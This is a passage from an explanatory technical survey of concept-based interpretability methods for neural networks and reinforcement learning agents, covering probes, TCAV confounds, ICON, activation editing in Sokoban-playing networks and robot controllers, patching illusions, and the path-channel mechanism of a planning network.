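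In the microscope test, a network that never learned to rely on a lens might still react when a dark ring appears in the picture, so the ring's true importance may not be exactly zero. Rane and colleagues avoid this problem by generating simple synthetic images from a known set of causes. They tested 100 concepts, 85 of which had no influence on the images and therefore could not affect the network. Some of these 85 were correlated with a concept that did influence the images. Across 90 trained networks, the importance measured with probes for such irrelevant concepts was 8 to 12 times higher at a correlation of 0.6 than at zero.

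In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of error in TCAV scores. They trained networks on pictures of coloured, textured shapes, with "contains a striped triangle" as one of the classes. When colour and shape were independent, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. When triangles were the only red shapes, "red" scored high too, and its CAV became more similar to the one for "triangle".

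The network classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it is unlikely to use "red". Their conclusion is plausible, but a network could give redness a little weight and still recognise every triangle. The CAV for "red" also encodes "not blue" and "not green", because each object has only one colour.

The layer matters as well. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence according to one layer and a negative influence according to the next, although probes could detect crosses in both with over 93% accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues measured such disagreement with

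consistency = |2 × (p − 0.5)|

where p is the share of layers that score the concept above the level of random vectors. If three layers out of four do so, consistency is 0.5. About 23% of the combinations of concept and class in their synthetic data scored 0.5 or less, as did 14% in a network trained on photographs. They suspect that the vectors in different layers capture different components of a concept, in which case the scores answer slightly different questions. For the driving policy, BaTCAVe gave a score of 0 in the last image-processing layer and 0.822 in a later layer, and Sagar and colleagues concluded that the steering errors did not originate in the image-processing part. The contrast is weak evidence for that, since a score of 0 only means that no derivative was positive.

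A CAV can also encode position. When Nicolson and colleagues fitted a vector to examples with stripes on the left, it represented "stripes on the left". This is useful for separating "skull on the left" from "skull on the right", but misleading if the CAV is labelled just "skull" and its examples happen to come from one side of the screen.

### Splitting a layer's variance among concepts

Rane and colleagues trace the false positives to scoring concepts one at a time. Their alternative, ICON, scores all the concepts together by how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains. The set of concepts should also include the outcome that the network predicts, such as the diagnosis, so that a concept does not score highly merely because it correlates with that outcome.

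ICON first looks for a weighted mix of concepts and a weighted mix of activations that vary together as strongly as possible. It subtracts what this pair accounts for and looks for the next pair, stopping when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total association. Within each pair, it then adds the concepts one by one, starting with the one that has the largest weight, and credits each only with the variance that the earlier ones have not explained. The shares add up to one:

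Σ importance(concept) + unexplained share = 1

Suppose "against a wall" explains 30% of a layer's variance and "stuck" explains 25% when each is measured separately, but "stuck" adds only 2% once "against a wall" is included. If "against a wall" has the larger weight, ICON assigns 30% to it and 2% to "stuck", leaving 68% unexplained.

On the skin-lesion network, ICON gave the microscope, which the network had not learned, a share of less than 1% in the last two layers. ICON also responded when a network did learn the shortcut. Rane and colleagues trained nine more networks with lenses in 10% to 90% of the melanoma photographs, and ICON's share for the lens at the output rose to 43% of what the listed variables explained. On the synthetic images, the importance ICON gave to irrelevant concepts rose by a factor of only 1.0 to 1.2 as the correlation increased. ICON also came closer to the true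 importances than seven other methods in the hidden layers. Part of its lead over probes and CAVs comes from the choice of measure, because the true importances were shares of variance, as ICON's scores are.

In one medical example, a network identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. A new network, trained as an independent check on data in which sex did not correlate with drinking, reached only 53.3%. A probe on the original network also ranked sex highly, but it ranked several health-related concepts highly too, so it pointed much less clearly to sex.

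The unexplained share measures how much the vocabulary leaves out, but it doesn't identify what is missing. In the skin-lesion networks it was about 80% or more in every hidden layer, so even a correct ranking of the listed concepts covered only a small part of what those layers contained. ICON detects only linear relationships, so the unexplained share also includes concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly.

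ICON's rule for shared variance is a convention, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge. When two concepts overlap, it is impossible to tell from the data which one accounts for the variance they share, so ICON assigns it to the concept with the larger weight. This reduces false positives. But if an agent responded to "stuck" and "against a wall" had the larger weight, ICON would give "against a wall" most of the credit.

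A concept can also account for much of a layer's variance without affecting the output. In the synthetic networks, where the true sources of variance were known, 72% to 84% of the traceable variance two layers before the output came from concepts that were visible in the pictures but irrelevant to the prediction. At the output, this fell to 1% or 2%. Even a perfect measure would therefore have attributed most of the earlier layer's traceable variance to concepts the network later discarded. Rane and colleagues recommend following each concept through the layers to the output and confirming any suspicion with a separate test. In an agent, a concept that persists to the output may still affect only the value head.

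### When the policy chooses the examples

Researchers assembled or generated the images in these tests, whereas an agent's policy helps determine which situations it encounters. Correlated concepts may therefore be a worse problem for agents than for image classifiers. This is an inference from how agents collect data. The measurements of the error come from image networks, and no known study has measured how much an agent's policy adds to it.

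Consider a game in which the character has to fetch a key and then open a door. If a researcher places the character at random, with or without the key, holding the key has nothing to do with being near the door. A competent agent fetches the key first, so 1,000 states from its play might look like this:

| | Near the door | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the key | 200 | 300 |
| Not holding the key | 10 | 490 |

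The agent's own behaviour has now created a correlation of 0.47 between the two concepts, which is within the range where Rane and colleagues saw probes go wrong. A CAV for "holding the key" computed from these states will probably also encode nearness to the door. If the agent opens any door it stands next to, "holding the key" could still score highly for the action of opening it.

A skilled agent also produces few of the examples needed to tell two concepts apart. A good Sokoban agent rarely strands a box, and when it does, the board may be unusually crowded. A CAV fitted to those few states could represent crowding as much as a stranded box. Concepts that depend on the agent's behaviour are even harder to isolate. Bush and colleagues give the example of whether the agent will solve the board within five moves. A researcher cannot set this directly, and most boards where it is true probably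 have few boxes left to push.

The correlations can also shift during training. If the agent learns to fetch the key first, the score for "holding the key" may rise because the sample of states has changed, even if the network processes the key as it did before. The skin-lesion network's probe scores similarly rose when only the test photographs changed. McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same human games for every version of AlphaZero's network.

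Researchers who study agents can often use a simulator to produce the missing combinations. For a network that predicts age from brain scans, Rane and colleagues could not assemble a test set in which employment status was unrelated to age, since some of the youngest age groups contained no retired people. In a game, by contrast, a researcher can put the character beside the door without the key as often as necessary. Kim and colleagues also describe relative CAVs, which separate two chosen sets of examples instead of comparing a concept with random ones. A researcher could fit one to boxes stuck against a wall and boxes free to slide along it, so that the wall no longer distinguishes the two sets. However, a constructed situation that the agent never reaches in play may produce activations unlike any in its training, and its sensitivity there may not match its sensitivity in normal play.

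## Changing a concept inside the agent and watching what it does

If an agent uses a concept, changing its internal representation of that concept should change its behaviour to match. For example, a Sokoban agent that walks round a box to avoid getting it stuck should push the box directly once a researcher overwrites the representation of "would get stuck" in its activations. TCAV only estimates the effect of a tiny change, whereas in an intervention the researcher makes a change large enough to alter the agent's action and then watches it play.

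### Removing a concept from a language model

The simplest edit deletes the concept. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this test for language models. The researcher trains a linear probe for a property, such as a word's part of speech, and removes the direction that the probe reads:

h′ = h − w · (w · h) / |w|²

where h stands for the activations and w for the probe's weights. If h = (1, 1) and w = (3, 4), then w · h = 7 and |w|² = 25, so the edited activations are (0.16, −0.12). The probe's weighted sum is now zero, as it would be for any other starting activations, so the probe can no longer detect the property. A new probe may still find it in another direction, so the researcher repeats the procedure until linear probes fail. If the model then gets worse at its main task, such as predicting words, it probably needed the property.

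Removing only the property is difficult. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) points out that the repeated removal also makes random changes to the activations, so the model may get worse for unrelated reasons. The paper shows that two newer techniques, mean projection and LEACE, are more selective.

Barez and colleagues contrast removal, which tests whether a network needs the information, with activation patching, which tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. Patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. For an agent, the more convincing test is usually an edit that should produce a particular new action, such as taking a specific different route, because the researcher can check whether the agent does what was predicted. Bad play after a deletion may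 only mean that the agent is damaged.

### A network that seems to plan

The two main studies of this kind on reinforcement learning agents both examine the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a 2019 network design that plays Sokoban well. Unlike MuZero, the DRC is model-free, meaning its designers did not give it a model of the game for trying out moves. It still plays as if it planned ahead. It does better than MuZero at Sokoban, and it solves more levels if researchers make it wait before its first move.

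The DRC has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board. For every square, each layer stores 32 numbers, called the cell state. Before each move, the network updates all three layers three times, and each square's update also uses information from neighbouring squares. The last part of the network turns the result into a move and a value estimate. This layout makes the DRC unusually easy to edit, because a researcher can change what the network represents about one square without editing the others.

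### Making the agent take the long way round

Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent planning in Sokoban would represent two facts about every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept has five possible values, which are up, down, left, right and never. Their procedure has three steps:

1. They train linear probes to predict both concepts from the activations.
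2. They decode the predictions for the whole board and check whether these form a plan that the agent develops and revises.
3. They edit the activations to represent a different plan and see whether the agent follows it.

In the first step, each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer stores at the probe's square. These probes did far better than probes that read the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network seems to store each prediction at the square it concerns.

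In the second step, the decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network appeared to extend routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and to replace routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the decoded plan became more accurate over the 15 extra updates. But the plan could be a by-product that the agent does not use to choose its actions.

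The third step tests that possibility. To make the network represent a value such as "never" at a square, the researchers added the probe's weight vector for that value to the cell state there:

g′ = g + w

The researchers designed 25 levels of each of two types and made eight versions of each level by rotating and mirroring it, for 200 levels per type. In the first type, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. The researchers added "never" to squares on the short path at every step, and added a direction to the first square of the long path until the agent stepped onto it. In the second type, three boxes stand next to targets and the fourth can travel by a short or a long route. The researchers made the same edits there with the probe for box directions.

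Without an edit, the agent takes the short route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers repeated the edits with vectors from five untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

| Layer | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random probe | Box's path: trained probe | Box's path: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
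| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The random vectors sometimes did surprisingly well. In layer 3, their success rates for the agent's path averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9. With five random vectors, that average and spread are possible only if at least one of them sent the agent the long way in more than two thirds of the levels. Perhaps any strong disturbance on the short path can make the agent avoid it, and these levels offer only one other route. The clearest evidence is therefore the result for boxes in layer 3, where the trained probes succeeded in 80.6% of levels and the random vectors almost never did.

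Two further observations support the conclusion that the agent acts on the plan. After the edits, the plan that the probes decoded from the rest of the board often changed to fit the new route. Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the network saved during training, and found that the copies whose plans the probes could decode well were the ones that benefited from extra thinking time.

### Smaller edits on harder levels

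Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and tested it on hard levels from a standard collection, which an agent cannot solve by always taking the most immediate gain. Their probe for box directions predicted moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

They also used a more precise edit. Adding a probe's vector raises its score by |p|², whatever the score was before. Taufeeque's team instead looked for the smallest change to the activations that brings the score up to a chosen level α. The answer is

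h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / |p|²

where p is the probe's weight vector. Suppose p = (3, 4), h = (1, 1) and α = 30. The current score is 3 + 4 = 7, so it has to rise by 23. Since |p|² = 25, the edit adds 23/25 = 0.92 times p, which gives

h′ = (1 + 2.76, 1 + 3.68) = (3.76, 4.68)

The new score is 3 × 3.76 + 4 × 4.68 = 30, as intended. If the score had already been 30 or more, the edit would have changed nothing. Adding all of p instead would give (4, 5) and a score of 32. For a probe with several directions, the researchers also set the scores of the other directions to zero, so that the network did not represent "up" and "left" at once.

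They then measured how often the edit changed the agent's action as predicted. The F1 score in the table combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
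| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

For three of the four probes, editing the information the probe finds hardly changes the agent's actions. The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the one for the agent's direction, but editing along it has slightly less effect. Someone who saw only the F1 scores might have included "it is going for the left-hand box" in an explanation with almost as much confidence as "it will push this box up".

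The results were different for box directions, although half of those edits still failed. Many of the failures made sense, because the agent tended not to follow an edit that would have pushed a box against a wall it later had to leave. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore added the best-case measure, which tries all three alternative directions for a box and counts a success if any of them works without stranding it. Three attempts make success easier, so its 82.5% is not directly comparable with 49.3%.

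The agent's "pacing" is evidence for the plan that doesn't depend on editing activations. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. When these circles begin, the decoded plan has an F1 score of 51, compared with 68 at matched moments without pacing, and it then improves faster than usual. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles. The agent therefore seems to pace to gain time to finish its plan, rather than because it is lost.

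The studies disagree about how the network arrives at a plan. Bush and colleagues think the process strongly resembles a search that works from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network scores several complete plans and picks the best, and found none, though they have low confidence in this conclusion. Settling the question requires tracing the computation itself, as later work on the network's "path channels" does, because editing a finished plan can't show how the network formed it.

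### Why the two studies disagree about the agent's path

Edits to the agent's direction worked in at least 90% of cases in one study and in 7% in the other. The two studies used the same network design, but their experiments differed in three ways.

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Hand-made, with a short and a long route that both work | Hard levels from a standard collection |
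| Edit | Changes squares along the short route and at the start of the long one | Changes only the current square |
| Success | The agent solves the level by the long route | The agent's action follows the edited direction |

Both routes in the hand-made levels lead to the boxes, so the edit only has to switch the agent from one workable plan to another. On a hard level, a step in a different direction may serve no purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues found something similar. When they built levels with two equally good options, their edits could lock the agent into one of them. In most other cases, the agent went back to a better plan once they stopped editing.

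The number of edited squares probably matters too. If a researcher changes one square, the activations for the surrounding squares still encode the old route, which contradicts the edit. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this may be why some of their edits fail. Bush and colleagues avoided much of this conflict by marking squares all along the short route as "never".

Another possible explanation for both results is that the DRC mainly plans where the boxes go and derives its own path from that. On a hard level, the box plan would then determine most steps, so an edit to the agent's direction would have little effect. In the hand-made levels for the agent's path, the boxes can follow the same plan whichever way the agent walks to them, so the edit can change the route. Running each team's edit on the other team's levels would help distinguish these explanations.

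Both studies edited plans, so their results support explanations such as "it goes round because it plans to push the box from the other side". They did not test explanations such as "it goes round because the box would get stuck", which give the reason one plan is better than another. The agent avoids getting boxes stuck, which suggests that the network computes something like this reason, but the concept it uses could be "against a wall" rather than "stuck".

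### Concept features in robot controllers

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports similar tests on vision-language-action models, which control a robot based on camera images and a written instruction. These models learned by imitating demonstrations, not from rewards, so they are not reinforcement learning agents. But like those agents, they choose each action based on the situation their earlier actions produced.

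The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features out of several thousand. They ranked the features for each concept, such as "bowl" or "open", by

score = d × frequency

where d is the difference in the feature's average activation between tasks with and without the concept, in standard deviations, and frequency is how often the feature is active. They then set chosen features to zero while the model π0.5 moved objects in a simulator. When they chose by concept score, the robot's success rate was 93% both before and after. When they chose a feature because it predicted the robot's movements, success fell by 14 percentage points.

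The concept features looked excellent as classifiers. In another set of ten tasks, the top feature for each concept perfectly separated the tasks that involved the concept from those that didn't. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some concepts occurred in only one or two tasks, and one of thousands of features is likely to fit such a pattern. Even when a feature classifies a concept perfectly, removing the concept might not change what the agent does.

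Other results differed from the 93% case. Across five models, removing a single concept feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations. But in most layers of the part of π0.5 that generates movements, removing one cut success by at least 50 points in 40% or more of the combinations. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) also found features that the robot needed to complete its task. In one example, π0.5 normally put a bowl on a plate in 97 steps, but with one feature set to zero, its arm became unstable and it ran out of time after 220 steps.

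Grant, Zhao and Wang also replaced whole states instead of single features. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and copied them into the model while it faced a different scene and instruction. The robot's movements followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. To test whether the activations represented "pick up the cup", the researchers used a real robot arm and moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its original place. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials with the recorded activations, and to the object without them. The copied activations were closer to "move to this point" than to "pick up this object". These two goals had led to the same movements until someone moved the object, much like "move right" and "get the coin" in CoinRun.

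### When an edit works for the wrong reason

A successful edit shows that a direction in the activations can influence the action, but not that the direction has the right label. McGrath and colleagues' warning that a probe may have found a confounder applies here, because the edit changes whatever the probe's vector encodes. Adding the wall-avoiding agent's vector for "stuck", (0.8, 0.6), would make the agent more likely to walk round the box, as expected if the vector represented "stuck", but the whole effect would come from the 0.8 on the activation for "against a wall". To separate the two, the researcher would have to change "stuck" while holding "against a wall" fixed.

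An edit can also work through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that simply copies its input x. It has three internal activations:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first activation varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero in normal use, so Makelov's team calls it dormant. The third carries the input to the output.

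Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher wants the network to behave as if it were 5. Copying the third activation from a run with input 5 does this. But the researcher could instead patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected activation with the dormant one. The original activations are (1, 0, 1), and the other run's are (5, 0, 5). The patch changes the original activations to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit appears to be a complete success, but it didn't change the third activation, which normally carries the input. The disconnected activation differed between the two runs, and the patch used that difference to switch on the dormant activation.

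Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2. In their sentences, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They looked for the information about which name came first using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as desired. The table shows what share of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed.

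| What they copied from the other sentence | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| A whole layer of neurons | −8% |
| One trained direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| One trained direction in the main stream between layers | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Copying the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but copying one direction within it removed nearly half of that preference. As in the small example, most of this effect disappeared when the disconnected part was removed. The direction in the main stream kept most of its effect, and further tests supported the view that it genuinely represents name order.

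Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because the genuine direction in the small network also fails the test. Part of the third activation's direction has no effect on the output, because a change in the second activation can cancel a change in it. Without that part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8. The suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the model's final answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They see the remaining effects as facts about how networks arrange information.

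The reply shows that removing the disconnected part cannot be the only test. It explains less well why one direction had a large effect when the whole layer had none. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a general explanation. If a state is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching the parts add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. In GPT-2, one direction accounted for 46.7% and the whole layer for −8%, so the rest of the layer must have contributed about −55%, offsetting the direction's effect.

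Methods that train a direction to have a large effect tend to find such parts. In 14 language models, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal of DAS, from making the new answer as likely as possible to matching the effect of switching the whole input. Just before the output, the direction's effect had been far larger than that of patching the whole state, and the new goal brought the two close together. They recommend comparing every trained direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place, because that patch involves no training.

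The Sokoban experiments are less exposed to this problem because the researchers trained their probes to predict labels, not to change moves. They are still somewhat exposed, because Taufeeque and colleagues tried several values of the strength α and kept the one with the best effect. Emneby and colleagues also found that a probe without a penalty on its weights can rely heavily on a direction that barely varies in normal use. Adding that probe's vector to the activations would push the network a long way along that direction.

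Edits also tend to produce activations that never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations for a class fill a circle of radius r centred at (0, 0). Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from the centre. They found that three popular kinds of edit to real language models also moved activations outside their usual range.

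An edit can push activations outside their natural range without undermining the result, as long as the difference doesn't affect the later layers. It does harm when the unusual activations switch on a hidden pathway, or change behaviour in situations that the experiment doesn't cover. Grant, Han and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to steer a robot may not care which pathway produced the behaviour, but someone who wants to explain the robot's normal behaviour has to. The researchers also showed that a penalty during training can keep DAS edits closer to natural activations without making them less accurate.

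The robot study includes a useful comparison with random edits. The activations that Grant, Zhao and Wang copied into π0.5 were far from normal for the scenes given to the model. At one layer, only 0.4% of them fell within the range that covers 95% of natural activations. Random edits of the same size pushed activations at least as far from normal, but the robot's movements then resembled the recorded task more than its own in only 45.5% of 200 episodes, where chance is 50%. Abnormal activations alone therefore cannot explain why the robot performed the recorded task. In Sokoban, random vectors succeeded erratically. Their results leave that explanation partly open for the agent's path but largely rule it out for the box's path in layer 3.

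### When an edit fails

If an edit leaves behaviour unchanged, the agent may still use the concept, since the researcher may have edited the wrong layer. Grant, Zhao and Wang replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler and tried to restore the goal by adding a single direction to the activations. They first tried layers 9 and 13 and found nothing. At layer 2, the same kind of edit let the robot complete the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 for the filler alone and 139 for the real instruction. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they might have concluded that the model has no such representation of its goal.

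An edit may also fail because it has the wrong form. In SmolVLA, a smaller model, editing with a single direction for the goal failed in all 150 episodes, whatever its strength. The model encodes the goal differently at each word of the instruction, so averaging over the words to get one direction destroys that information. When the researchers copied the activations word by word instead, the robot succeeded in 44 of 50 episodes.

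Networks can also hold the same information in several places. Grant, Zhao and Wang think this is why so many of their single-feature removals had no effect. If they are right, the concept whose removal left success at 93% may survive in other features. Makelov and colleagues mention a related problem in language models, where normally inactive components take over when a researcher disables the usual one. In the DRC, the squares around an edited square can have a similar effect because they still encode the old plan. An agent's 7% response to an edit of a concept's direction is therefore a lower limit on how much the agent uses that concept.

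An edit that is too weak may leave the action unchanged, while one that is too strong can make the agent move at random, as Taufeeque and colleagues found. A researcher who gets no effect can try other layers, strengths and combinations of squares. But each attempt is another chance to find an edit that works by accident, so a successful edit has to be tested on new levels and against random vectors given the same number of attempts. An edit for a different concept is also a useful comparison. When Grant, Zhao and Wang gave π0.5 the direction for another task, it completed the chosen task in only 2 of 150 episodes.

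## Checking concept labels against a reverse-engineered agent

A researcher who edits an agent's activations has to guess where the agent stores a concept. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later traced much of the computation behind the plans of the DRC, the network that plays Sokoban, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Researchers can therefore check the guess for this network by comparing the human-chosen probes with a partial account of its mechanism.

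### How the network builds a plan

Each of the DRC's three layers passes on 32 numbers for every square of the board. The first numbers from all the squares form one map of the board, the second numbers form another, and so on. These maps are called channels, and the three layers have 96 in total. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel by hand and labelled 75.

| What the channel represents | Number of channels |
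|---|---|
| Squares from which a box will move in one direction | 20 |
| Squares from which the agent will move in one direction | 10 |
| A mixture of several directions | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Mainly the targets, sometimes the boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | 21 |

The first three groups are the 59 "path channels". If a box has to move two squares down and then two squares right, a "box down" channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a "box right" channel on the next two. After correcting for channels that are shifted by a square or use negative values, the researchers could read the plan from these channels without a probe.

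The network builds the plan with kernels. A kernel is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every square, so that each square's new value depends on the squares around it. The process works roughly as follows:

1. Kernels that read the image of the board activate path channels next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Other kernels extend these beginnings by one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Separate kernels let a path turn, but their weights are smaller, so paths go straight where they can.
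3. Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels, which stops a path from running through them.
4. The extension kernels also spread these negative values back along the path, which removes the dead end.
5. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.
6. The network copies the box's path into the agent's channels, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box it pushes. It then picks out the action at the agent's current square.

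The same kind of kernel can both extend a path and remove it. As a toy example, suppose a path runs rightward through squares A, B and C into a wall. Each square's new value is the average of its old value and its right-hand neighbour's old value, while the wall's value stays at −2.

| Update | A | B | C | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.60 | −2 |
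| 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −1.30 | −2 |
| 3 | 0.45 | −0.60 | −1.65 | −2 |
| 4 | −0.08 | −1.13 | −1.83 | −2 |

After four updates the whole path is negative, and another route can take its place.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the pruning step on 512 levels. They found moments when part of a path was about to collapse next to a negative square, and made the negative value positive. This preserved the path in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves, but in only 48.9% for channels that store imminent ones. They think the second figure is lower because negative values in those channels also serve other functions, such as selecting between competing directions. In a separate level with two equally good routes, they removed the kernels that connect "down" and "right", and both routes stayed active.

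The researchers also used this account to fix a failure on boards much larger than those used in training, where activity in the path channels fades before a long path is complete. They multiplied the kernels that maintain the path by 1.2, and the network solved zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares, where it had previously failed above 15 × 15. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because nobody could have worked out which weights to change from a channel's label alone. However, the clear kernel patterns come from averaging over many kernels, and most individual kernels deviate from them, often by a shift or an extra square.

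The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, so an observer would probably say that it chooses the shorter one. An experiment on a single level suggests that the network instead favours the path that connects first or most strongly. The researchers started the network with two unfinished paths already in its activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer path. When they left three squares to complete on the longer path and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter. Short paths normally connect first, so "it took the shorter route" is a good description of the behaviour but an incorrect explanation of it.

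### What the probes got right and what they missed

The path channels store the same future moves that the earlier probes predicted, so the probes had detected the network's plan. Bush and colleagues also correctly suspected that the network searches from both ends.

But a linear probe adds up all the activations it reads, so each probe was summing several path channels. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. This weakens edits based on the probe. Suppose a probe gives a weight of 0.6 to a path channel and 0.8 to a channel that has no effect on the move. The smallest edit that raises the probe's score by 10 adds 6 to the path channel and 8 to the other, so 6.4 of the 10 points come from the channel that has no effect. Someone who knows which channel matters can change only that one.

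The table compares edits to the channels with edits along the probes that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024. It shows how often each kind of edit changed the agent's action as intended.

| What the researchers edited | Box movement | Agent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Path channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
| Probe direction | 82.5% ± 2.5 | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

These are best-case scores, which count a success if any of the alternative moves works. For boxes, the two scores differ by only 3.8 points, and their margins of error overlap slightly. The probe scores also come from hard levels, while the channel study used medium-difficulty levels unless otherwise stated, which may explain part of any difference. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation". This fairly describes the agent probe, but the box probe steered behaviour nearly as well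 as the channels did.

The agent's channels score lower than the boxes' channels because they affect the move only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the researchers also included cases where it was. This supports the idea that the 2024 edits to the agent's direction had little effect because the network derives much of the agent's path from its plan for the boxes.

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, the researchers erased those channels' memory. At each step they set the channels' previous values to zero and let the network recompute them from the latest observation. The network then solved 57.6% fewer levels. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced the number solved by 10.5%, and erasing that of a random 37 path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference. The test only shows how much the network relies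 on a channel's memory, not whether it needs the channel at all. The other 37 include the channels for the next action, which the agent needs to move sensibly but which the network computes from scratch at every step.

The probes missed a distinction between near and distant moves. Some path channels store moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others store moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This matters when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network keeps the second push in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term one after the first push. The probes accurately identified the direction of the next move on each square, but they could not have revealed the later moves because their concept allowed only one answer per square.

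The probes also could not show how the network arrives at a plan. The 2024 study had found no sign that it compares complete plans, but the kernels show that it compares competing directions at a single square. The strength of their activations decides between them, and this does not track the reward closely. For example, every step reduces the agent's reward, but the activations do not fall as a path gets longer.

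The channel labels are also concepts that people supplied, and the researchers checked them by predicting each channel's values from 17 features, five describing the current board and twelve describing future moves. The predictions correlated with the actual values at 66% for box channels, 51% for agent channels and 48% for mixed ones. These figures are lower limits, since simple yes-or-no features cannot capture how a plan develops. But the 21 channels without a label reached 40%, which fell to 16% without the features for future moves. This drop suggests that the unlabelled channels also contain information about the plan, although the researchers describe them as not very useful. The boundary between mixed and unlabelled channels therefore looks blurred.

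None of the labels is "stuck". A push into a corner may lose because no path leads from the corner to a target. In that case, "the box would get stuck" would fairly summarize the result but would not name anything the network represents. However, the researchers mention "deadlock prevention heuristics" in the short-term channels without tracing them, so the network may have some way of detecting stuck boxes. Even with this much of the mechanism known, the most natural explanation of the agent's detour remains unconfirmed.

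### Naming what the network already contains

With a probe, researchers choose a concept first and then look for activations that match it. Other methods start with the activations and name them afterwards, which avoids limiting the explanation to concepts chosen in advance. But people still choose the names, so they can still confuse a concept with a proxy for it. For example, if a neuron is active on boards where a box is in a corner, "stuck" and "against two walls" fit equally well.

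Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, automated the choice of name. They wrote simple concepts for Lunar Lander and blackjack, such as "the player's total is 17", and searched for the combination of up to five, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that best matched each neuron. Their measure of a match is

J = (states where the neuron is active and the formula is true) / (states where at least one of these holds)

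In the blackjack agent, neuron 28 matched "the total is 17, 18, 19, 20 or 21" with a score of 0.92. Its connections add more to the value of sticking than to the value of drawing a card, which makes sense for a high total.

A high score can also be uninformative if the concept is true in most states. Neuron 6 matched "the total is not 9, 10 or 11" with a score of 0.89. If the total is 9, 10 or 11 in a tenth of the states, a neuron that is always active would score 0.90 for the same concept.

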